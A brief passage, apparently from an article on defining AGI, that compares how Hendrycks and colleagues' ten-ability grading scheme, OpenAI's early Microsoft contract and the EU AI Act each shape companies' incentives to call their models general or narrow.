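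The schemes make it harder for companies to profit from vagueness, though to different degrees. Anyone can grade a model on the ten abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. OpenAI's early contract with Microsoft gave it an incentive to declare AGI. The AI Act instead gives companies a reason to argue that their models are narrow, because a company that calls its model general takes on legal duties.
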